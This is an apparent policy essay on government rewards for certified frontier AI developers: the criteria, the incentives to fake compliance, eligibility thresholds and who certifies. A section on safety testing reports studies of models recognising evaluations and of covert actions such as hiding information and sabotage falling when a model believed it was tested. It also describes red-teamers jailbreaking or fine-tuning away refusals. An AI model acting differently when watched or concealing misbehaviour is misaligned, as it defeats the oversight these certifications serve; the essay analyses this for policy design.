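# Rewarding certified responsible frontier AI developers: tax credits, trade terms, and the risks of exclusion and capture

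## What these schemes are and when a reward can work

In a reward scheme for responsible AI development, a government sets a standard of conduct for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, checks which of them meet it, and gives those companies an advantage. This might be a tax credit, better terms of trade, a public contract or some protection in court. Companies can decline to join without breaking the law, but they don't get the reward.

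Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers usually define them by the amount of computing used to train a model, and sometimes also by revenue or spending. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that the framework behind the draft would cover a developer only if its models are very large and it has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The draft's computing threshold is reportedly 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), but that figure comes from a social media post by the investor David Sacks, reproduced in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026), and not from a published text. Sacks complained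 that the threshold would eventually cover much smaller companies.

Certification has a settled meaning outside AI. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) defines it as an attestation that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. In a reward scheme, it is a formal finding, by a government or a body that the government recognises, that a developer meets a published standard. A licence differs from a certificate because operating without a licence is unlawful. The certifier grants or refuses the certificate, and either examines the developer itself or leaves that to a separate assessor. California law and a US federal bill call a private body that assesses developers or their models an "independent verification organization".

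All these schemes risk exclusion and capture. Exclusion means keeping a developer out for reasons other than how responsibly it behaves, such as its size, its nationality or the way it releases its models. Capture means steering a public scheme towards the interests of the companies it should oversee.

### How a scheme runs

The government first publishes criteria, which might include having outsiders test each new model for dangerous biological knowledge before release. A developer then applies, and the certifier checks whether it meets the criteria. This check can range from reading the application to auditing systems and working practices. A developer that passes receives a certificate for a fixed period. The certificate entitles it to the reward, which often comes from another part of government, such as the tax authority. When the period ends, the certifier checks the developer again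 and either renews the certificate or lets it lapse. If the certifier learns of a serious breach before then, it can withdraw the certificate, and the government may also claw back (demand the return of) a reward it has already paid.

Cihon and colleagues describe two ways certification can fail. The certificate may misdescribe the company, because the check was poor or the company deceived the certifier. Or the certificate may be accurate but useless, because the criteria do not produce the safety their designers wanted. For example, a developer could honestly pass every test even though the tests miss the one behaviour that matters. Better inspection can fix the first problem but not the second.

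### Early history and the position in December 2026

The closest early precedent is a voluntary trustmark that Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, proposed in 2018 under the working title of the Turing Certificate. His *Overcoming our mistrust of robots in our homes and workplaces* (2018) compares it to the Fairtrade logo on coffee. Consumers and governments would favour companies that carried the stamp. According to *Trustmark needed to ensure ethical application of AI*, CEDA's report of one of his speeches, Finkel insisted that voluntary did not mean self-certified. Independent auditors would examine both the product and the company's processes. He saw government purchasing as the strongest incentive and, as Government News reported, told a Sydney audience that contracts reserved for certified suppliers would be extremely valuable to them.

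Australia had not enacted Finkel's proposal by 2021, when Cihon and colleagues reviewed it. They also note that it would have certified low-risk AI systems. It is therefore a precedent for frontier certification only in form. In a later speech, *Your answers are only as good as your questions*, Finkel claimed only "tentative steps".

Malta launched a voluntary government certificate for AI systems in the summer of 2020, with a dedicated regulator and accredited auditors. Officials expected companies to apply because public buyers, businesses and consumers would want certified systems. Nobody had applied by May 2021, when Cihon and colleagues wrote about the scheme. This is thin evidence because the scheme was less than a year old, but it shows that a working certifier is not enough by itself to attract applicants.

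Work aimed more directly at frontier developers starts with *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI. They asked how competing AI companies could cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Their answers included economic incentives from governments and a reward specific to the industry, early access to the newest computing hardware. They did not propose a certificate.

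As of December 2026, no government is known to offer a tax credit or trade preference for certified responsible frontier development, though the American record is the easiest to follow and a small scheme in another country could have escaped notice. Governments have so far adopted duties and pledges. *United States*, a survey by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists no tax or trade reward. It does list a California law in force since January 2026 that makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, a New York law that takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028. The logic of the California law, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, is that developers design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify it. At the federal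 level there are several bills, none of them yet law, and a September 2026 White House accord signed by six companies. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a self-regulatory plan built on internal controls and independent audits.

### Why a government might pay for safety

The economic argument for rewarding responsible AI developers begins with how gains and losses are divided. A developer that builds a more capable model keeps most of the revenue. If the model fails badly, much of the damage falls on people who never bought it, and the company can only pay compensation up to the value of what it owns. Askell and colleagues conclude that companies will spend less on preventing such harm than society would want.

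Competition makes this worse. If one developer trims its safety testing to ship sooner, its rivals expect to fall further behind and have a reason to trim too. They can all end up in roughly the same positions as before but with more dangerous products, even though each might have preferred that everyone keep testing. Askell and colleagues describe this as a game in which a company maintains its safety spending only if it expects to gain more from doing so than from cutting it, given its guess about what the others will do. A reward for maintaining safety spending raises the value of that choice whatever rivals do, so it can help even where companies do not trust each other.

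The argument depends on developers gaining a real advantage from coming first. Askell and colleagues concede that they may not, since latecomers do better in many markets, and present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases.

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) notes that a laboratory that finds and shares a better safety technique pays for the research, while its competitors use the result for free. The public wants the technique to spread, but the laboratory has a reason to keep it secret if safety helps sell its product. A subsidy is the standard remedy for this kind of research.

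Buyers mostly cannot tell which AI product is safer, so they cannot reliably reward its developer by choosing it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to AI: when customers cannot distinguish good products from bad ones, they discount every claim equally, and the careful firm cannot charge more for its care. The paper cites a small survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Publishing more information does not fully solve the problem, because a company that documents its weaknesses gives plaintiffs and competitors material to use against it, while a company that stays silent avoids that risk. A credible certificate could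 let buyers see which product is safer, and if enough of them cared, the government would not need to add any money.

### Reward it or require it?

Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, makes the fullest recent case for rewards. He calls his approach catalytic regulation, which uses tax credits, purchasing preferences and official honours to encourage safety, whereas ordinary regulation relies on penalties. His case is partly political, since Washington has been hostile to new restrictions on AI and a senator can vote for a tax credit without voting to restrain an American company. He also argues that because nobody yet knows how to make these models reliably safe, a law written today might lock in the wrong methods, whereas paying for research would improve the standard that a later law adopts. Courts could also come to treat the practices of rewarded firms as the standard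 of reasonable care in negligence cases.

He also argues that a reward can influence a company that already has plenty of money, because the purpose is to change where the next team of engineers or batch of chips goes. His example is OpenAI, which publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time and, by his account, gave the team 1% to 2%.

Arbel's conclusion that catalytic regulation has positive expected value "with little downside" and forecloses no other policy is too generous. A careless check produces a false certificate, which is worse than none if customers and officials relax because of it. Public money can pay for work that a company would have done anyway. A scheme can also weaken the case for binding law. Askell and colleagues note that industries sometimes regulate themselves to forestall the government. Arbel also says that tax credits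 impose no compliance costs and do not slow development, but earning any certificate worth paying for will add some compliance costs and slow development somewhat.

Arbel's best historical example is mixed evidence. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Arbel cites it as proof that a safety culture can come before regulation. Askell and colleagues compare it with Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme in the US chemical industry with a weaker reputation. They suggest that the nuclear programme has worked better because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose real sanctions.

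Supporters of prohibition object that a company can decline a reward and carry on with dangerous conduct. If one reckless developer can cause a catastrophe, certifying the others offers little protection. There is also a moral objection, since society does not normally pay people to refrain from endangering their neighbours. Representative Sara Jacobs made the political argument in the announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026): "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." The Act is so far only an outline, which its sponsors published on 19 November 2026 ahead of a bill. It would require safety frameworks and incident reporting, with civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

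Other proposals differ on how much to forbid. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". It also describes a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Anthropic's draft is more permissive. According to Baker Botts, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that grave harm was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, and result from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can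 Be Halted* contrasts the draft with the views of experts who want much stricter rules.

Prohibition also has a weakness, because someone must be able to write the rule. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory disclosure as the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Cihon and colleagues review research on certification in other industries, which finds that compliance is higher under mandatory programmes but that voluntary ones sometimes achieve the same result at lower cost.

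Arbel largely accepts the central objection, granting that positive incentives alone may not bring every company up to a high standard, and he presents them as a complement to law. The remaining disagreement is about which conduct to require by law and which to reward. A reward is the wrong instrument where a single company's refusal could be disastrous. It is much better suited to work above the legal minimum, such as research that legislators do not yet know how to require, where a refusal means only that the public misses an improvement.

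### When a company joins, and when it cheats

Even within those limits, whether a reward works depends on simple arithmetic. All dollar figures and probabilities from here on are invented to show how the conditions fit together.

Let R be the value of the reward and C the extra cost of meeting the standard. A developer joins honestly if R is greater than C. Suppose a careful firm would need to spend $30M, because it already does most of what the criteria require, and a careless firm would need to spend $90M. A reward of $50M leaves the careful firm $20M better off, but the careless firm would lose $40M by complying, so it stays out. With any reward between $30M and $90M, only the careful firm gains by complying, so the certificate is evidence to outsiders that its holder is careful.

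But the careless firm has not changed its behaviour. To get it to comply, the government must offer more than $90M, and if it offers everyone the same sum, it will pay over $180M for compliance that costs the firms $120M. A scheme that identifies careful firms well may therefore do very little for safety, and changing how careless firms behave is expensive.

C should count spending only if the certificate causes it. If the careful firm had already planned $25M of its $30M, its true C is $5M, and the $50M reward buys $5M of new safety work. The reward then has little additionality, the term for work that happens only because of a reward. C should also include the commercial cost of delay. In the kind of race Askell and colleagues describe, a few months lost to testing could matter far more than the auditors' bill. A $50M reward is at most 5% of the research budget of a developer that spends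 the $1 billion a year named in Anthropic's framework.

A low C also does not always mean that a developer is responsible. Some studies in Cihon and colleagues' review find that firms with higher revenues adopt certified practices more fully because they can afford to. A small, scrupulous developer could face a higher cost than a large, indifferent one with a compliance department, and a reward that screens by cost would then exclude the scrupulous developer.

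The remaining possibility is to fake it. A firm can spend a little on looking compliant, claim the reward and hope. Let p be the chance that the certifier catches it, F the penalty if so, and f the cost of the pretence. Assume that a firm which is caught also loses the reward. It keeps R with probability 1 − p, pays F with probability p, and pays f in any case, so faking beats staying out when

(1 − p)R − pF − f > 0.

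With R = $50M, F = $20M and f = $5M, the left-hand side is 45 − 70p, in millions. This is zero when p is 45/70, so the certifier must catch more than about 64% of fakes to deter them. If it catches only 30%, the left-hand side becomes 30 − 0.3F, and the penalty F must exceed $100M.

Weak checking also tempts firms other than the careless one. These are the options at a 30% chance of detection and a $20M penalty.

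| Choice | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | $0 | $0 |
| Comply honestly | +$20M | −$40M |
| Fake compliance | +$24M | +$24M |

Faking compliance is the most profitable choice for both. A firm that would have met the standard honestly under a competent certifier now has a reason to skip the work and still file the paperwork, so the scheme makes matters slightly worse than before.

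If the government cannot claw back a reward it has already paid, a firm caught faking compliance loses only the penalty. With the same figures, faking would then earn the firm at least $25M even if the certifier caught it every time. A larger reward does not solve the problem either. At R = $100M, the careless firm could gain $10M by complying honestly, but it would gain more by faking unless the chance of detection rose above about 71%.

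Similar arithmetic applies to a legal duty. If obeying the law would cost a careless firm $90M, and the firm has a 30% chance of being caught if it disobeys, it has a financial reason to obey only if the fine exceeds $300M. The case for prohibition is therefore strongest where the state can stop the conduct outright and does not have to rely on fines to deter it.

The recommendations of Cihon and colleagues fit this picture fairly well. They want continuous assessment by independent assessors who gather their own evidence, which raises p, and a high penalty for failing, which raises F. They also want an assessment light enough not to deter good applicants. These aims conflict because certifiers can fail honest firms as well as pass dishonest ones. Suppose the penalty is the $100M needed to deter faking at 30% detection, and an honest firm that wrongly fails must pay it too. The careful firm,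 which stood to gain $20M, does better to stay out if it puts the chance of a wrongful failure above about 13%. Vague criteria raise that chance, since a firm cannot be sure of meeting a standard that two examiners would read differently.

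## Setting the criteria for membership

Before drafting criteria, a government has to decide what the certificate describes, who may apply and what kind of evidence counts. A drafter could borrow parts of three American documents.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed a tax credit for safety research and lists the conditions in a short memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would impose safety duties on developers and fine those that break them. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary pledge by six companies.

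The bill is unlikely to become law as written. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records only its introduction on 23 July 2026 and its referral to two House committees. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its lead authors, has since begun to rewrite it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), she released an outline on 19 November under which stronger state laws would survive, but no full text had followed by the end of that month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that she may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, and wants new disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The July text is therefore mostly useful as a source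 of definitions.

### Company, model, framework or country

Companies are the obvious thing to certify because they receive the tax credits and public contracts. A company-wide certificate can also cover matters that testing a finished product cannot, such as who has the authority to delay a release, or how staff use a new model before the public sees it. But a well-run company can still release a dangerous model and keep its certificate. ARI recounts that OpenAI's safety evaluators reportedly rushed their work on GPT-4o in 2024 to keep the company ahead of competitors. An internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's own standard for harmful persuasion, which buyers could not have learned from a company certificate issued earlier that year.

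The alternative is to certify each model. Some of the voluntary promises that AI companies made in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applied to individual models. They covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and the document listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among those a new model had to exceed. A company whose model only matched GPT-4 therefore did not have to run the promised tests on it.

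Models also change after release. A developer may connect one to the internet, let customers retrain it, or publish its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves). The FRONTIER Act would call such a step a "substantial modification" if it makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, and the Commerce Department would write the detailed test. A certificate for a model needs a similar rule, or it will soon be out of date.

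A third possibility is to certify the safety framework, the document in which a developer explains how it will measure and control the worst risks. This is inexpensive to begin, since an examiner can start by reading the document, but the examiner must also find out whether the plan is good enough and whether the company follows it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a "large" developer would need a yearly audit of whether it had substantially complied with its own framework. Only a "very large" developer would also need an outside body to judge whether the framework was adequate. A developer in the lower tier could therefore pass its audit by promising little and doing what it promised. The bill limits this by telling the Commerce Department to set minimum contents for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, though the effect would depend heavily on how demanding those minimums were.

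Finally, a government could certify a developer's home country. The US Federal Aviation Administration does something similar for airlines. It assesses whether a foreign country's regulator supervises its airlines to international standards, and restricts all of that country's airlines if the regulator falls short. Certifying countries suits trade terms, because governments negotiate those with each other, and it spares developers from admitting foreign inspectors. But eligibility would then depend on nationality, so a careful developer in an uncertified country would be excluded while a careless one in a certified country would be admitted.

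The most workable unit to certify for a domestic reward is probably the company together with a dated list of its models. The company qualifies through its practices, and each new model must qualify separately before it is added to the list.

### Who may apply

The FRONTIER Act classifies developers by training compute, revenue, and AI spending. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. It is "large" if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if, over the same period, revenue exceeded $5 billion and AI spending was at least $10 billion.

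The bill would place more duties on larger developers. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also need the public framework and the yearly audit. Verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department would continually assess very large developers as well. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, gives the reason in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026): "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way."

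The two money tests apply together, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion on training but sold almost nothing would not count as large and would not need a framework. The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill avoids this by requiring either high revenue or high research spending. The revenue thresholds also differ widely between proposals. Fifty million dollars over 36 months is about $17 million a year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Utah's HB 286, which used the same 10²⁶ operations, reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year. That is about thirty times as much. The bill died in the Utah Senate.

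These thresholds are meant to spare small firms from regulatory duties, but in a reward scheme they would shut those firms out of the benefits. If a government copied the "large" tier into a tax credit, a start-up with $10 million in revenue and an excellent safety record could not apply, while a competitor a hundred times its size could collect the credit and advertise the certificate. A drafter who takes definitions from a regulatory bill therefore has to check whether meeting each one brings a burden or an advantage.

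Without a threshold, even companies that make restaurant-booking chatbots could apply, and certifiers would spend their time on products that could never cause a catastrophe. It would be better to base eligibility on how dangerous the model could be, with no minimum for the company's income. Computing power is a rough measure of that danger, and it becomes less accurate as better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. The FRONTIER Act would tell officials to consider such advances when they review the thresholds every two years, but it would only let them raise the thresholds. If next year's dangerous model needed half as much computing, officials could not lower the threshold to cover it without a new law. A reward scheme with the same rule would exclude efficient developers whose models fell below the threshold but were just as dangerous.

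### What the applicant must show

An applicant can offer evidence of the money it has spent, the procedures it follows or the results it has achieved.

Spending is the easiest criterion to check. Invoices and payrolls prove that the company paid people to do something, and tax authorities have long experience in reading them, but they don't prove that the work was useful. ARI would reward only spending above the previous year's level, and only in eight fields, which include alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values), protection against attackers, data privacy and human-AI collaboration. Some of these fields are close to ordinary business. A company already studies how people work with its product to keep them using it, and protects its servers to prevent theft of its models. It could easily relabel such work as safety research in its accounts.

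The memo's requirement to publish findings is a partial safeguard because it lets other researchers see what the money paid for. However, the memo allows redactions for security, and a company could publish a lot of harmless research of little value. A test based on spending growth also ignores how much a developer already spends. A developer that has spent heavily and steadily for years earns nothing, while one that slightly increases a tiny budget qualifies.

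Procedures come closer to the conduct that matters. An audit can show that a company tests each model before release, that a named person can stop the launch, and that staff know how to report a failure. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's framework would have to explain, among other things, what level of capability it treats as potentially catastrophic, how it checks each model against that level, how it uses the results to decide on release and internal use, and how it protects unpublished weights. The developer would also have to explain any significant change to the framework within 30 days, which would make it harder to quietly weaken a promise just before a launch.

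A company can meet a procedural criterion while carrying out the procedure badly. In the GPT-4o case, the evaluations took place and would have met a criterion that required only evaluation before release. Duball relays a more recent New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives pressed for faster model testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. A criterion should therefore specify the minimum time, access and independence of a test, since a company in a hurry will cut these first.

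The public cares about results, but they are hard to use as a criterion because the disasters in question are so rare that a clean record means little. If a company causes disasters at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in three years is e^(−3λ), or about 5% when λ = 1. Three clean years are therefore only just enough to rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, a company that causes a disaster every year on average. They do little to distinguish a rate of one disaster in ten years from one in a thousand years.

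Smaller incidents are more common, but a criterion that counts them rewards the companies that look for them least. A safer criterion requires companies to report incidents promptly and penalises only concealment.

The FRONTIER Act does contain a standard for results. Very large developers would have to reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it, with catastrophe defined by the same casualty and damage figures as in Anthropic's draft. The standard includes no method for weighing, for example, a cure for a disease against a small chance of an epidemic, so two honest assessors could disagree about the same model. A very useful model could also pass with a risk that would make a less useful one fail. This may be tolerable as a direction to a regulator, but a company deciding whether to spend $30 million on qualifying for a reward would find it hard to plan around.

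### Three sets of conditions compared

| | ARI tax credit | FRONTIER Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposal | House bill, in committee | Voluntary pledge |
| Who is covered | Any company with qualifying research spending | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with framework duties for "large" ones | The six companies that signed |
| Money | Safety research spending above the previous year's | None required; spending only helps to set the size tier | None |
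| Procedures | Public safety policy with seven elements | Public framework covering every frontier model | Internal controls, a team to check them and a board committee |
| Results | None, but findings must be public | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk ("very large" developers) | Controls must work "as intended" |
| Outside check | Treasury and the tax authority | Yearly audit, plus an assessment at least every six months for "very large" developers | External auditor or evaluator |
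| If the company falls short | No credit | Up to $1 million per violation per day | No announced penalty |

The ARI proposal lists its seven elements only as headings: risk assessment, ethical commitments, security, bias, transparency, incident response and human oversight. The Treasury would set the detailed rules with advice from other agencies. Unless it required more, a company could qualify by writing a paragraph under each heading.

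In the accord's text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, each company promises internal controls on its models' capabilities and behavior, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking. An internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a developer with low ambitions for its controls could pass easily. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together in regular meetings.

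The accord has since become a little firmer. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after a meeting with the signatories on 3 December, the White House said they had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. If those standards are specific and public, a certifier could adopt them. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a line in which the signatories accept that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". At present the accord describes a useful arrangement of people and committees, but specifies very little about how safe a model must be.

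ARI's conditions are the most objective of the three and the least related to danger. Only the FRONTIER Act would have an outsider judge whether the precautions are good enough, and only for the biggest companies.

### Why a high safety score proves little

Many safety tests measure something other than safety. This is a problem for an obvious solution to these difficulties, which is to certify models that score above a pass mark on a standard safety test. Such a test would be cheap and objective, and it would treat every company alike.

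In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined many language models' results on general tests of ability, such as reasoning and knowledge, into one capability score for each model. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark followed that score. Many followed it closely, including a widely used test of truthfulness, so a developer could look safer by training a bigger model. On a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, though, more capable models scored as less safe, as one would expect. Even the choice of metric mattered, since one common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy rose with capability and another did not.

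The models in that paper are now outdated, but a certifier can still repeat its method before adopting any test. If a test ranks models by "safety" in nearly the same order as they rank by general ability, the most capable models will get the certificates. Those models most need checking, and the largest companies make most of them.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found further problems in an expert review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many did not clearly define the quality they were supposed to measure, and only about 16% came with statistical tests for comparing models. Without such tests, a certifier cannot tell whether a model that scores 81 against a pass mark of 80 passed by chance.

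The more serious difficulty is that models can recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that, given one example of each kind, it would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

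In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its user or sabotaging a task. The rate of covert action in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also remarked more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning to include more such remarks, covert action became rarer, and when they altered it to include fewer, covert action became more frequent. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model thought it was being tested. These results are for 2025 models. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues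 concluded that it had since become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

Testing can still reveal failures. If outsiders get a model to help design a pathogen, the safeguard has failed, regardless of how the model interpreted the situation. A good result is much weaker evidence, so a certifier should consider it alongside records from real use and attempts by hostile experts to break the safeguards.

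### A draft set of criteria

The following criteria are an illustration and no government has adopted them.

1. Any company may apply, whatever its size, nationality or way of releasing models, if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It may also apply if outside tests show that a smaller model has similar abilities in biology, chemistry or hacking.
2. The certificate lists the company's frontier models. The company keeps it only while every frontier model it releases is on the list, and a substantial modification needs a new entry.
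3. The company publishes a framework that states which test results trigger which safeguards, and what it will stop doing if a safeguard is not ready.
4. An outside assessor chooses the tests, keeps some of them secret, and reports how often the model showed signs of recognising them. A score on a public benchmark is not enough to pass.
5. Outside experts get four weeks to obtain seriously dangerous help from each model, in the form in which the company will release it. If the company keeps the weights private, the experts also try to steal them.
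6. A named officer can stop a release, and the company reports serious incidents to the certifier within 72 hours. Only concealment counts against it.

The criteria set no minimum for safety spending, because a company that meets the fourth and fifth cheaply has done nothing wrong. Without the second criterion, a developer could submit its most harmless model, collect the reward and release a different one.

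The first of three invented applicants is a large developer that keeps its weights private. It had $20 billion in revenue over the past 36 months and spent $30 billion on AI, so it would count as very large under the FRONTIER Act. It has a long framework with something under each of ARI's seven headings, and it has built all four layers of the accord. It still fails the third criterion, because in the framework it promises only "safeguards appropriate to the level of risk" and nobody could show that it had broken that promise.

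The company's test results also need careful interpretation. In 30% of the runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a test, and it misbehaved in 1% of those. It misbehaved in 6% of the rest. The company reports the average, 4.5%, but the rate in real use is likely to be closer to 6%, or higher if the model sometimes recognised a test without writing it down. This gap is a reason for concern, but it doesn't reliably measure the effect of recognising a test, because the two groups of tests may also differ in difficulty. The experts fail to steal the weights or get past the safeguards, but a sensible certifier would still withhold the certificate until the company had put real triggers in its framework and supplied data on misbehaviour in actual use.

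The second applicant is a start-up with 45 employees, $8 million in revenue and $300 million in AI spending, most of it on a single model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Under the FRONTIER Act it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not need a framework or an audit, and a reward reserved for the large tier would exclude it. Under this scheme it can apply. Its framework is twelve pages long and names a trigger for each danger. It has no board committee of the kind the accord describes, but its head of safety can stop a release, which satisfies the sixth criterion. In the second week the experts extract dangerous instructions by spreading a request over a very long conversation. The start-up adds a filter, the experts try again and fail, and the company gets its certificate. Its clean incident record did not count, because it had not yet released anything. The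 assessment takes about as much work as it would for a very large developer, which is a much heavier burden for a firm of this size.

The third developer publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and alter its models. It had $900 million in revenue and spent $2 billion on AI, which makes it large under the bill. Its framework is clear and its officers have the right powers. But the experts test each model in "the form in which the company will release it", so they may retrain it, as any user could, and within two days they have stopped it from refusing dangerous requests. The fifth criterion then depends on what help the model can give. The company's smaller model passes because it offers nothing beyond what a library would, but its flagship fails because it gives real help with a pathogen.

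Under the second criterion, the company cannot hold the certificate for the small model and also publish the flagship. It can keep the flagship on its own servers behind filters and apply again on the same terms as the large developer, or publish it and go without the reward. Supporters of open release would say this excludes them indirectly. They could fairly point out that outsiders find flaws in open models that nobody would find in closed ones, and that the draft gives no credit for this. The reply is that the criterion applies the same test to everyone, whether the released product gives strangers seriously dangerous help, and that the closed developer has to show its weights are hard to steal.

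However the criteria are worded, a company can change a closed model the day after learning that the certifier misjudged it, but nobody can recall an open one. The experts should therefore attack open weights with the best tools available, including ones that ordinary users do not have yet, because copies of the weights will still be circulating when users get those tools.

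## Choosing who certifies and keeping the certifier independent

The draft criteria give outside experts four weeks to attack each model. The certifier has to employ those experts, protect the secrets they see, and stand by their findings when a developer facing a launch deadline disagrees. A government can do this work itself, license private firms to do it, or leave it to a body that the developers run together.

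### Agency, private firm or industry body

In the United States, the natural agency to certify developers is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. It currently works through voluntary agreements with developers (Hatheway, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, 2026). In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress require a CAISI evaluation before the most capable models are released, and that CAISI also certify private assessors. Khan criticizes that plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, and asks why private assessors should be the default. Governments turn to private inspectors when they have too many inspections to handle, but there are only about five frontier labs. An agency might start sooner, would not depend on fees from the companies it examines, and could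 draw on classified knowledge of weapons.

CAISI's weakness as a certifier is staffing. Khan estimates that a House draft implied about $100 million a year for the agency, and expects experts to be scarcer than computing power because industry pays them so much more. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so models would be more likely to go unexamined when the agency was busy. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. Missing the deadline is less dangerous in a reward scheme because it only delays the certificate, though the delay would hurt some applicants more than others.

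An agency also answers to politicians. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes how the administration put export restrictions on an Anthropic model and later lifted them without explaining why, yet treated a similar OpenAI model very differently. Third Way asks whether Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon played a part, but does not prove that it did. Even so, a certificate worth tens of millions of dollars would give officials another favour to grant or withhold.

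Private certifiers are further from politics and can pay market salaries. A government can license several, so that one firm's collapse does not stop the scheme. But the developer usually picks and pays the firm that certifies it.

Certification by an industry body has at least one reputable precedent. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the German inspection organisations that now test cars and medical devices. Members who insure each other have a good reason to want honest inspections. AI developers would have less reason, because much of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on outsiders. The White House accord creates no such body and, according to National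 Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, no certification process.

The table shows how the arrangements differ in practice. The agency column follows OpenAI's proposal where it is specific, the private column follows the FRONTIER Act, and the last column describes how a members' association would probably work.

| | Government agency | Licensed private certifier | Industry body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers | The developer under examination | Members, through dues |
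| Who sees confidential material | Agency staff, who may also use classified material | The certifier and its subcontractors; federal officials on request | The body's inspectors, perhaps including people from rival firms |
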